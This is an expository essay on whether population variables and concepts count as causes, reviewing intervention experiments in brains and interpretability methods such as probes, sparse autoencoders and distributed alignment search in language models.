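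They then pushed the network's activity during the delay. A push along the choice dimension mostly faded, and the network chose the same side as before. A large enough push along certain residual dimensions flipped the choice, although each of these dimensions accounted for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation. The results were similar when they disturbed selected neurons, as one would in a real experiment. Disturbing the 20 to 30 neurons most closely aligned with an influential residual dimension flipped the choice. Disturbing the neurons most closely aligned with the choice dimension had only a temporary effect, even though their firing rates differed by about 15 spikes per second between left and right trials, compared with 0.3 for the residual neurons.

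Two equations can illustrate how this works. Let c be the position on the choice dimension, with negative values for left, and let r be the position on a residual dimension:

dc/dt = −c + 10r

dr/dt = −r

Both variables fade if left alone, but r strongly influences c, and c has no influence on r. The solution for c is

c(t) = (c₀ + 10r₀t)e⁻ᵗ

where c₀ and r₀ are the starting values. Suppose activity starts at c = −1 and r = 0, and the network commits at time 1 to whichever side c is on.

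| Push at the start | c just after the push | c at time 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −0.37 | Left |
| Raise c by 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.18 | Left |
| Raise r by 0.5 | −1 | 1.47 | Right |

In the first and third rows, c has the same value just after the push but the choices differ, so setting c to −1 is an ambiguous manipulation with respect to the later choice. Recording r as well removes the ambiguity, much as recording the magnetisation of each group of nuclei does for the spin echo. Engineers and neuroscientists call this kind of temporary growth non-normal amplification. In the fitted network, it occurs across about ten dimensions before activity settles into one of two attractors.

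Residual pushes can also arise naturally. In a network that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted to single trials, the natural fluctuations that distinguished errors from correct choices had both coding and residual parts. Changing the network's inputs along the coding dimensions alone did not reliably produce errors, while inputs with a larger residual part did.

These results are about a model, and one of them follows from how the team built it. Pushes at right angles to all ten dimensions had no effect on the choice because the network's connections transmit only the ten corresponding weighted sums of activity, so one neuron can't influence another in any other way. The brain may not have this property, so the result doesn't show that ten population variables are enough there. The contrast between choice and residual dimensions has more independent support. *Feedforward amplification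 in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding* (2023) predicted from recordings in the same area that directions with little choice selectivity would strongly influence behaviour, and Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues report that experiments with targeted light stimulation in mice match this prediction.

A disturbance can also reach frontal cortex by different routes. After a brief disturbance to frontal cortex in one hemisphere, choice activity often recovers with help from the other hemisphere. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (2023) found that briefly silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure connected to frontal cortex, can persistently bias this activity. An experimenter who measured only the initial shift in frontal cortex could not tell whether it would last.

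### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

In male mice, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes more active as a fight escalates. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) found that this activity moves along an approximate line attractor, and proposed that position on the line represents the intensity of an aggressive state. The evidence was mainly observational, so the slow changes in activity could have come from another brain area.

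Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating chosen cells. Their equipment held the mouse's head still, so it couldn't fight. Many of the neurons that are active when a mouse fights are also active when it watches other mice fight, so they recorded each mouse as it watched. They then fitted a model with two dimensions, a slow one along the line and a fast one at right angles to it. Next, they removed the other mice and used a laser to activate five neurons that contributed strongly to one dimension or the other. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

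Activating five neurons of the slow dimension moved the population's activity along the line. Activity fell slowly after each pulse but did not return to its original level, so the effects of successive pulses added up, levelling off at about the third. Activating five neurons of the fast dimension briefly pushed activity off the line, and it then returned to nearly the same place. When the team first moved activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position, not the starting point. Activating neurons that belonged to neither dimension had no effect on either.

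Pushing activity off the line changes the microstate but has little effect on its later position along the line. The slow variable is therefore less sensitive to this kind of change than the choice variable in the frontal-cortex model. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) reports the same kind of return to the line in freely moving female mice after a different intervention, inhibiting neurons in the same region with light.

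Vinograd and colleagues also varied how many slow-dimension neurons they activated to move activity along the line. Activating one raised activity in the others, and activating five raised it more. When they excluded the target cells and their neighbours from the analysis, activity in the remaining slow-dimension neurons still built up with successive pulses, so the persistence was not confined to the stimulated cells. Across eight mice, the strength of the connections between these neurons explained 87 per cent of the variation in how slowly activity faded while the mice watched a fight.

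However, the experiment did not compare two different groups of five neurons that moved activity equally far along the line. Stimulation also caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice, so the experiment provides little evidence about effects on aggression. Its evidence for a well-defined effect concerns the population's own future activity.

Work on visual cortex comes closer to a systematic comparison of versions. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) activated more than 1,000 groups of neurons with similar visual preferences in 15 mice. Depending on the size of the group, the surrounding network either strengthened or suppressed the matching response. Activating neurons that prefer vertical lines can therefore either increase or decrease the activity of neighbouring neurons. Group size might count as part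 of the macro-variable's value, since a larger group usually produces more total activity. If so, the results show that the effect depends on the amount of activity, and a test of versions would have to compare different groups that produce the same amount.

### Cognitive states as abstractions of neural states

The formal account of causal abstraction has also reached neuroscience. Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, define a cognitive state as a causally meaningful abstraction of a neural state. On their view, neural activity constitutes boredom and does not cause it. Boredom can still cause unhappiness, provided that the two levels are consistent in two ways:

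- **Behavioural causal consistency:** all neural states in a cell give each behaviour the same probability when an experimenter sets them.
- **Dynamic causal consistency:** all neural states in a cell give each possible next cognitive state the same probability when an experimenter sets them.

The second condition is strong lumpability, stated for interventions. In the paper's example, an animal has four neural states, two of which make up "foraging" and two "recuperating". States in the same pair give the same probabilities of moving, feeding and resting. This satisfies the first condition but not necessarily the second. If one foraging state led to recuperating 10 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, both would still give the same probabilities for the animal's current behaviour, but "foraging" would not have a well-defined effect on what it did next.

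Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues applied the idea to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They used 18-minute recordings of 107 to 131 neurons in each of five immobilised worms. They trained classifiers to estimate the probability of each behaviour from the neural activity, grouped neural states with similar probabilities, and tested whether the sequence of groups was a Markov chain.

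In the worm the researchers describe in most detail, the sequence of behaviours alone was not a Markov chain. One reason is that the label "slowing" covered two situations. Slowing tended to lead to one type of reversal after a turn towards the belly and to another after a turn towards the back. With three cognitive states, the two kinds of slowing fell into different states, and the test no longer found evidence of dependence on earlier states. The model also divided long reversals between two states. In one, the worm began a belly-side turn in 3.04 per cent of time steps, and in the other in 0.17 per cent. The researchers subtracted the average neural activity in one state from that in the other to obtain a specific pattern of stimulation that should make such a turn more likely.

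Nobody has stimulated the worms to test this prediction, and the existing data fall short of what the formal definitions require. The worms could not move, so earlier researchers had inferred their behaviour from the activity of particular neurons. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues excluded those neurons from their classifiers and acknowledge that they could establish only observational consistency with behaviour. The Causal Coarsening Theorem implies that establishing causal consistency would usually take only about one experiment per cognitive state.

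They make the stronger claim that a Markov chain of cognitive states is enough for dynamic causal consistency. The doubling map is a counterexample, because its symbols form a Markov chain but setting a symbol is ambiguous. Their argument excludes such cases by assuming faithfulness, which well-defined effects of coarse variables often violate.

The statistical test is also lenient, so passing it is weak evidence that the past has no influence once the current state is known. For each worm and number of states, the researchers kept whichever of 100 groupings looked most like a Markov chain. Models with anything from three to 19 states passed. With 19 states, fully checking whether the state before last matters involves 19³ = 6,859 probabilities, but each recording contains only about 3,100 time points.

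### Partitions of brain dynamics

An older proposal identifies mental states with stable partitions of neural activity (Atmanspacher and beim Graben 2018, *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, the later text of a 2007 paper). If activity settles into fixed points or repeating cycles, each cell of the partition is the region of states that leads to one of them. If activity is chaotic, the partition has to be generating, which means that the infinite sequence of cells the activity visits identifies its starting microstate. Dividing the tent map's interval at 1/2 gives such a partition. Atmanspacher and beim Graben argue that psychological descriptions based on partitions that are not generating can be incompatible with one another, which might explain why psychology has been hard to unify.

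A generating partition guarantees that a whole sequence of mental states preserves the information in the neural dynamics, but not that setting a single state has a well-defined effect, as the doubling map divided at 1/2 again shows. The first case, in which activity settles, is therefore more promising for interventions, because settling removes the details that distinguish one version of a state from another.

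In *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008) looked for states that brain activity settles into. They used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp, from a patient with a form of epilepsy. The patient had frequent seizures lasting a few seconds and stopped responding during them. They expected two mental states, present and absent, and tested whether an algorithm could find them without being told when the seizures occurred.

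The algorithm first divided about a million measurements from 19 electrodes into 32,768 small cells and counted how often activity moved from one cell to another. From the table of these transitions, it calculated a series of timescales, which measure how slowly the system forgets different distinctions between cells. If λ is one of the table's eigenvalues, the corresponding timescale is

T = −1/ln |λ|

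Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.9, for instance, give timescales of about 99 and 9 steps. A gap this large suggests a natural choice for the number of states, because the distinctions above the gap last much longer than those below it.

With the raw voltages, the largest gap was a factor of 2.15 and suggested three states. One state covered normal activity, but during seizures the recording switched rapidly among all three. A seizure is a large oscillation, so a snapshot taken as the wave passes through its middle can resemble normal activity, even though what follows is very different.

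Allefeld and colleagues therefore replaced the voltages with the direction and strength of the dominant oscillation at each moment. The largest gap rose to a factor of 4.23 and suggested two states, which matched normal activity and seizures except for brief lapses. When they kept only the direction, the largest gap fell to 1.21 and the states were no longer distinct. The useful macro-variable was thus the strength of the oscillation rather than the voltage at a single moment.

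The study covered one patient with an unusually conspicuous condition and involved no intervention. Also, changing the recorded scalp voltages need not change the brain activity they measure, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the air pressure. For example, feeding a large artificial signal into the electrodes would make the recording look like a seizure without affecting the patient.

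### Causes or summaries?

The case for treating population variables as causes rests on experiments in which finer details of neural activity stopped affecting the outcome. In frontal cortex, the end point still predicted the lick after a disturbance. In the hypothalamus, a push off the line faded while a push along it lasted, and the effect spread to neurons the laser had not touched. These results support the end point as a cause of the lick and the position on the line as a cause of later activity, but they don't show that every population variable calculated from the same recordings is a cause.

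The opposing argument is that researchers usually choose the weights to predict behaviour or to capture as much variation as possible, and neither goal favours variables with well-defined effects. The clearest example is the choice dimension, which predicts the lick well, even though the fitted network's decision could change while the choice variable at first stayed the same. Results like those from visual cortex also show that stimulating similar cells can have opposite effects.

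A neuron adds up its inputs with weights that depend on its synapses, so it responds to a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. The objection that neurons respond to their own inputs and not to a statistical summary is therefore only partly right. But the neuron's weights need not resemble the ones that best predict a lick, so evidence about what one brain area transmits to another bears on whether the brain uses a population variable, but the fact that someone can read a choice from the activity does not.

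Brain-machine interfaces remove this uncertainty for one outcome. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (2019) reviews experiments in which a program called a decoder converts recorded neural activity into cursor movement. The recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and the researchers know exactly how it combines their activity. If it uses two weighted sums, any two activity patterns with the same sums move the cursor in the same way. These sums are population variables, and they cause the movement because the researchers built the decoder to respond to them.

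## What is set when a concept in a neural network is changed

Anyone who runs an artificial neural network can choose the activity of every neuron, which an experimenter stimulating a brain can't do. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Together, the activations form a continuous microstate. A researcher can read all of them, set any of them exactly and let the later layers continue from there.

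Researchers usually want to change a concept, though, rather than 4,096 separate numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers use the field's tools to identify candidate coarse variables, such as "the text is polite" or "this city is in Asia". Each is a macro-variable computed from the activations, so setting it leaves most of the microstate undetermined.

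### How tools define a concept

Like many population variables in neuroscience, a linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Its weights are chosen so that the sum predicts a concept as well as possible. With 4,096 activations, fixing the sum still lets the activation vector vary in 4,095 independent directions.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The decoder approximately rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. In *RAVEL* (2024), Huang, Wu and colleagues trained an autoencoder that turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features. Nobody chooses the features' meanings in advance, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

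Distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesis about which concepts a network uses. It looks for a group of directions, called a subspace, that plays the role of one concept.

| Tool | Value of the concept | Microstates that share a value | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Weighted sum of activations | All vectors with that sum | Add a vector |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strength of one feature | All vectors that the encoder maps to that strength | Clamp the feature to a chosen strength |
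| Distributed alignment search | Coordinates in a subspace | All vectors with those coordinates | Swap in coordinates from another input |

Very many patterns of activations can correspond to the same value of a concept, and each edit produces just one of them. Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, and there are several ways to choose the vector. For example, in a network with two activations, polite texts might average (3, 2) and rude texts (1, 0), while a politeness probe outputs only the first activation. A researcher could add (2, 0), which is in the probe's direction, or (2, 2), which is the difference between the averages. Both raise the probe's output by 2, but only (2, 2) also changes the second activation.

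Researchers can also clamp a feature in more than one way. They read a feature with the encoder's weights but write it with the decoder's, so re-encoding the edited activations may give a different strength from the one they set. Replacing the activations with the decoder's output also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. To avoid this, researchers can add to the original activations only the change that the edit makes in the decoder's output.

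Ablating (removing) a concept can mean setting its value to zero, to its average, or to its value on a random input. If a probe's reading normally lies between 20 and 40, a reading of zero is extreme and doesn't represent the concept's absence.

### Swapping a value from another input

An interchange intervention avoids arbitrary values by taking them from another run of the network. A small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how this works. A network has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. It computes

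H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂

H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if O is positive.

| Inputs | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| False, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| True, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| True, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The network always gives the right answer. Suppose somebody thinks that the neuron H₁ stores the first input. They can test this in four steps:

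1. Run the network on a base input, here (false, true).
2. Run it on a source input whose first value is true, here (true, true), and record that H₁ is 0.60.
3. Run the base input again with H₁ fixed at 0.60. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".
4. Compare this with the hypothesis. With the first input changed to true, both inputs would be true, so the answer should be "true". The test fails.

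With (true, false) as the source, H₁ is 0.94, the output is 0.08 and the test succeeds. Both swaps were supposed to set the first input to true, but they have different effects, so swapping H₁ is an ambiguous manipulation of that concept.

Rotating the two activations by 20 degrees removes the ambiguity:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

These equations undo the network's rotation, which had spread the concept over both neurons, so Y₁ equals the first input and Y₂ the second. Both sources now supply the same value, Y₁ = 1. Rotating back to the original neurons after the swap gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, for which the network outputs "true".

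### Distributed alignment search

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it as follows:

1. Write down a coarse causal model of the task, and choose one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer, a token and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
3. Start with a random rotation of the activations. This is the alignment map.
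4. For many pairs of base and source inputs, rotate both activation vectors, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare each output with what the causal model predicts for the same swap. Adjust the rotation to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the agreement stops improving, then test the rotation on new pairs.

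The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = pairs for which the network and the causal model agree after the swap ÷ all pairs tested

Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a small network that took two pairs of objects and judged whether the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The best subspaces for the two equality relations had an accuracy of 100 per cent, while the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached only 60 per cent.

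### What the accuracy score leaves unchecked

Interchange intervention accuracy compares versions, since different source inputs can share a value of the concept. A score of 100 per cent means that every version tested had the effect the causal model predicts. But the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

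The network with two inputs has 16 possible pairs of base and source. Swapping H₁ gives the right answer for 15 of them, or 94 per cent, although H₁ is the wrong variable. In 12 pairs the swap shouldn't change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would score 75 per cent. Swapping H₁ succeeds in three of the four pairs where the answer should change. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn that careless sampling of inputs can leave out crucial cases of this kind. They also test only inputs that the model answers correctly, which is common practice, so the scores don't cover its mistakes.

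Even when the score is perfect, it can also be unclear what the experimenter has changed. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that appeared to represent whether the first word implies the second, with 100 per cent accuracy. A further search split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping the subspace had therefore replaced both words, not just the relation between them. When they tried to split the equality relation in the other network the same way, accuracy fell to chance.

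The score also counts only the outcome that the causal model describes, so it misses side effects on other outcomes.

### Benchmarks for side effects

*RAVEL* measures effects on several attributes at once, for cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, a researcher tries to change Paris's continent by copying part of the model's activations for Tokyo into those for Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but should still say that people in Paris speak French. The Cause score is the share of prompts for which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share for which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average.

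On Llama 2 7B, ordinary distributed alignment search scored 56.5 per cent for entities it hadn't seen in training, and sparse autoencoders scored 48.6. The best method, at 60.1, was a version of distributed alignment search that also trained the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged. These figures are less impressive than they look, because if the model answered every prompt correctly, an edit that did nothing would score about 50 per cent by leaving every other attribute unchanged.

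With ordinary distributed alignment search, changing a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 per cent of the time. The additional training greatly reduced this side effect, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be inseparable in the model. If country and language are, no intervention on the model can change a city's country without also changing its language.

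These 2024 results come from one model. *SAEBench* (2025) has since made the same test a standard evaluation for sparse autoencoders. In this evaluation, a learned mask selects the features to copy from Tokyo to Paris.

*MIB* compares methods on newer models. One of its tasks uses four-choice school science questions. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its answers A to D, and the source question labels them W to Z and has its first answer correct. Copying the position from source to base should make the model answer "A", while copying the letter should make it answer "W". If both questions used the labels A to D, either copy should produce "A", and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

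The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B as an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer letter | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 88 (99) | 74 (84) |
| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) |
| Selected principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) |

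Mueller and colleagues conclude that distributed alignment search performs best and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than neurons. At the best layer, however, the first three methods perform almost equally well. Learning a subspace helps mostly by finding the variable in more layers. Even the best subspace for the answer's position gave the wrong result in about one case in six, so some versions or contexts still did not match the causal model.

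Steering also has side effects. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, list earlier findings that adding a vector often makes text less fluent and less varied, and changes unrelated behaviour unpredictably. A direction can also predict a concept accurately without giving reliable control over it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The prediction may work because some other concept, represented in an earlier layer, influences both the probe's reading and the refusal. Changing the reading may then not affect the refusal.

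### Activations that never occur naturally

Even a swap between two natural inputs can produce an unnatural state. In the small network above, swapping H₁ from (true, true) into (false, true) gave H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 0.94, a combination that no input produces. Swapping Y₁ gave a state that the network also reaches without intervention.

Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for a concept fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The only convex shape that contains every such combination of its points is a box with sides parallel to the swapped coordinates.

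Grant and colleagues then measured the distance between edited and natural activations in language models. They tested adding a difference between averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three left the edited activations further from natural ones than natural activations are from each other. Clamping can move activations much further, since some experiments have multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15.

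A network in an unnatural state may produce the expected answer in an unusual way. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial network that has three hidden units and answers "A" if the sum of their activations is positive. Two kinds of input belong to class A and two to class B. The experimenter takes the average difference in activations between the classes and adds it to the activations for each B input.

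| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A". The first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The second works through unit 1, as a natural A input can. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the added vector represents class A, without seeing that half of the evidence comes from a pathway the network never normally uses.

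The example also shows that averaging members of a class can produce something outside it. The average of the two natural A states activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

Grant and colleagues tried to keep edited states closer to natural ones by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values of all the variables. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. In a second test, subspaces that produced states closer to natural ones also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes unusual pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

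### Stable regions

Many departures from natural activations are harmless because different activations can give the same output. A stable region is a set of activation vectors that all give the same output, so different versions of an edit have the same effect on the output if they all stay inside one region.

Stable regions can differ greatly in size, even in a simple network. In the two-input network, the state for (false, false) is 1.27 units from the nearest state with a different answer, while the state for (true, true) is only 0.06 units from one. A researcher therefore needs to set the second state much more precisely than the first to avoid changing the answer.

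Grant and colleagues define a related idea, the behavioural null-space. It contains every change v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for all activation vectors x in a chosen set, where ψ stands for the rest of the network's computation. The simplest case is a direction to which the next layer gives no weight. They also describe a subspace that affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. Replacing 2 with 5 there has no effect, even if 5 never naturally occurs alongside the other activations. The voltage ranges of a digital circuit work in the same way, but researchers have to find a neural network's stable regions by experiment.

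A region that is stable for one outcome or context may not be stable for another. An edit can leave the model's most likely answer unchanged but alter the probabilities of the others. It can also change an intermediate layer without changing the final output, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

Grant and colleagues call an effect that appears only in some contexts a dormant behavioural change. They add a third possible answer, "C", and an extra context signal to their artificial network. When this signal is zero, the edited B input of the first kind gives the answer "A", as intended. When the signal is 0.9, the same edit gives "C", although no natural input would give "C" at that signal level. Nobody can test a language model in every context, so an edit that is harmless on one set of prompts may not be harmless on others.

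### Concepts that lie on a curve

Adding a vector moves activations in a straight line, but some concepts follow a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with each day next to the days before and after it. Months also formed a loop, while letters and ages lay along open curves.

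Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and someone wants to change Monday gradually into Thursday. One path follows the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday. The other is a straight line. Its midpoint lies only 0.22 from the centre, almost equally far from all seven days, so it corresponds to no particular day. "Halfway from Monday to Thursday" could therefore mean the midpoint of either path.

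The experiments with the real model matched this picture. For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activations with 50 points along each path and recorded the output. For weekdays, probability passed smoothly from one day to the next along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The outputs' total deviation from those the model normally produces was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast in an experiment aimed at making a model's output match a chosen probability distribution.

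Both paths from Monday to Thursday start and finish at the same activations, so they give different results only when the change is partial. This is a problem for ordinary steering because the researcher has to guess how far to move.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, but the match was imperfect, especially for ages. This is good evidence that the curve matters for these tasks. As with a brain's neural manifold, restricting interventions to the curve is a choice that can be tested. The method needs labelled examples and a known order, as Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) note in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, and few concepts are as orderly as the days of the week. Their paper proposes a version that does not use labelled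 averages.

### Counting characters

A linear probe can predict a concept's value very accurately even when the network represents the concept on a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line. A linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in this count. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variation among them.

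The model uses the curve to detect the end of a line by comparing the current count with the line's width. One component rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which produces a strong match just before the line is full. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, their product would grow with both and would not peak near the end of the line. Two activation vectors with the same straight-line reading may therefore affect this comparison very differently if only one is on the curve.

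Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with a sentence in which 42 of 50 characters were already in use. The next word, "aluminum", wouldn't fit. Subtracting the average activations for the true count and adding those for another count changed the model's tendency to start a new line, even when they changed only the six dimensions. They edited the last two tokens together, keeping the two counts six characters apart as in the original sentence. Changing one token alone would have given the model two contradictory counts.

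The measured effect also depends on the range of inputs tested. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports another experiment on line breaking, which removed the directions that carried the count at one layer. Removing them had little effect within the usual range of line widths, but errors grew as the lines became longer.

### Cutting a continuous concept into features

Tools that look for discrete features divide the counting curve into overlapping pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, including one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Each feature grows stronger and then weaker as the count rises. A feature at half strength can therefore mean a count below or above its peak, and setting that feature alone doesn't determine which. The two or three neighbouring features that are active together determine the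 count fairly precisely, so the natural variable to set is the whole group.

The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues found similar counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, but some of these features split into separate ones for different line widths. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues that found more serious differences. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and the larger autoencoder's features could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's.

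Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature for all working days and a larger one has a feature for each day. If the small autoencoder's feature points to the average of Monday to Friday on the idealised circle, clamping it moves the activations towards a point only 0.36 from the centre, which again represents no particular day. With the larger autoencoder, the researcher has to choose a day, and each choice gives a different answer to what day comes next.

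Lin and Liu take the findings of Leask and colleagues as evidence that an autoencoder may not recover the network's true features. That is a fair objection to claims that a particular list of features is the only correct one, but features can still be useful as causal variables because one system can have several valid coarse descriptions. The feature for working days could have a well-defined effect on whether the model outputs that an office is open, even if its effect on the model's answer about which day comes next is ambiguous.

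## How a concept can pass a causal test without being used

Interchange interventions test whether setting a concept has the effect that a causal model predicts, but not whether the network uses the concept when nobody intervenes. For example, swapping fruit of equal weight could not distinguish the shop, which weighs the whole bag, from the market, which does not. The problem is harder in neural networks because researchers usually search for an alignment map that makes the swaps succeed. A search with enough freedom can find edits that produce the predicted answers through computations the network never performs on its own.

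### Alignment maps without limits

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, so it looks for concepts only along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit, and some concepts lie on curves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible transformation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect match in every network, given five conditions:

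- The inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The small network that reports whether two inputs are both true illustrates the idea of the proof. It outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. An odd algorithm for the same task first checks whether the inputs are equal, then outputs "true" if they are equal and the first one is true. This algorithm is always right, but the network never compares its inputs.

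An alignment map can supply the missing comparison. It describes each state by two coordinates, an equality coordinate for whether the inputs are equal and another that identifies the input. Swapping the equality coordinate can produce four new states in which it is wrong for the input. No input produces these states, so whoever builds the map can assign them to any unused activations, including ones that give the algorithm's answer.

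| Inputs | Equal? | Algorithm's answer if "equal?" is switched | Activations (H₁, H₂) chosen for the switched state |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, false | Yes | False | (−1, −1) |
| False, true | No | False | (−2, −2) |
| True, false | No | True | (2, 2) |
| True, true | Yes | False | (−3, −3) |

All 16 pairs of base and source now agree with the algorithm, because each swap either changes nothing or leads to one of the four chosen states. The accuracy is 100 per cent, but the map is only a lookup table filled with the algorithm's answers. The same idea works for a countably infinite set of inputs. The second condition ensures that the activations identify the input, the third ensures that suitable activations exist for the switched states, and the fifth ensures that the answer is right when a swap changes nothing.

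The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) almost surely meet the second condition before training. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from examples. Their first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the expected algorithm fitted the first layer of a small network much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant information. With non-linear maps, the fit was almost perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even on a network with random weights. However, no map got far above 50 per cent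 for an algorithm that merely copies the first object before working out the answer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

A second task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The hypothesised variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and the fit was perfect when the models had random weights. The fits to models that had not learned the task go beyond the theorem, which requires that the network solve it.

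These maps had learned much about particular names. Their accuracy was low on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Testing on new names therefore exposes this kind of false match, at least for the maps in the experiment.
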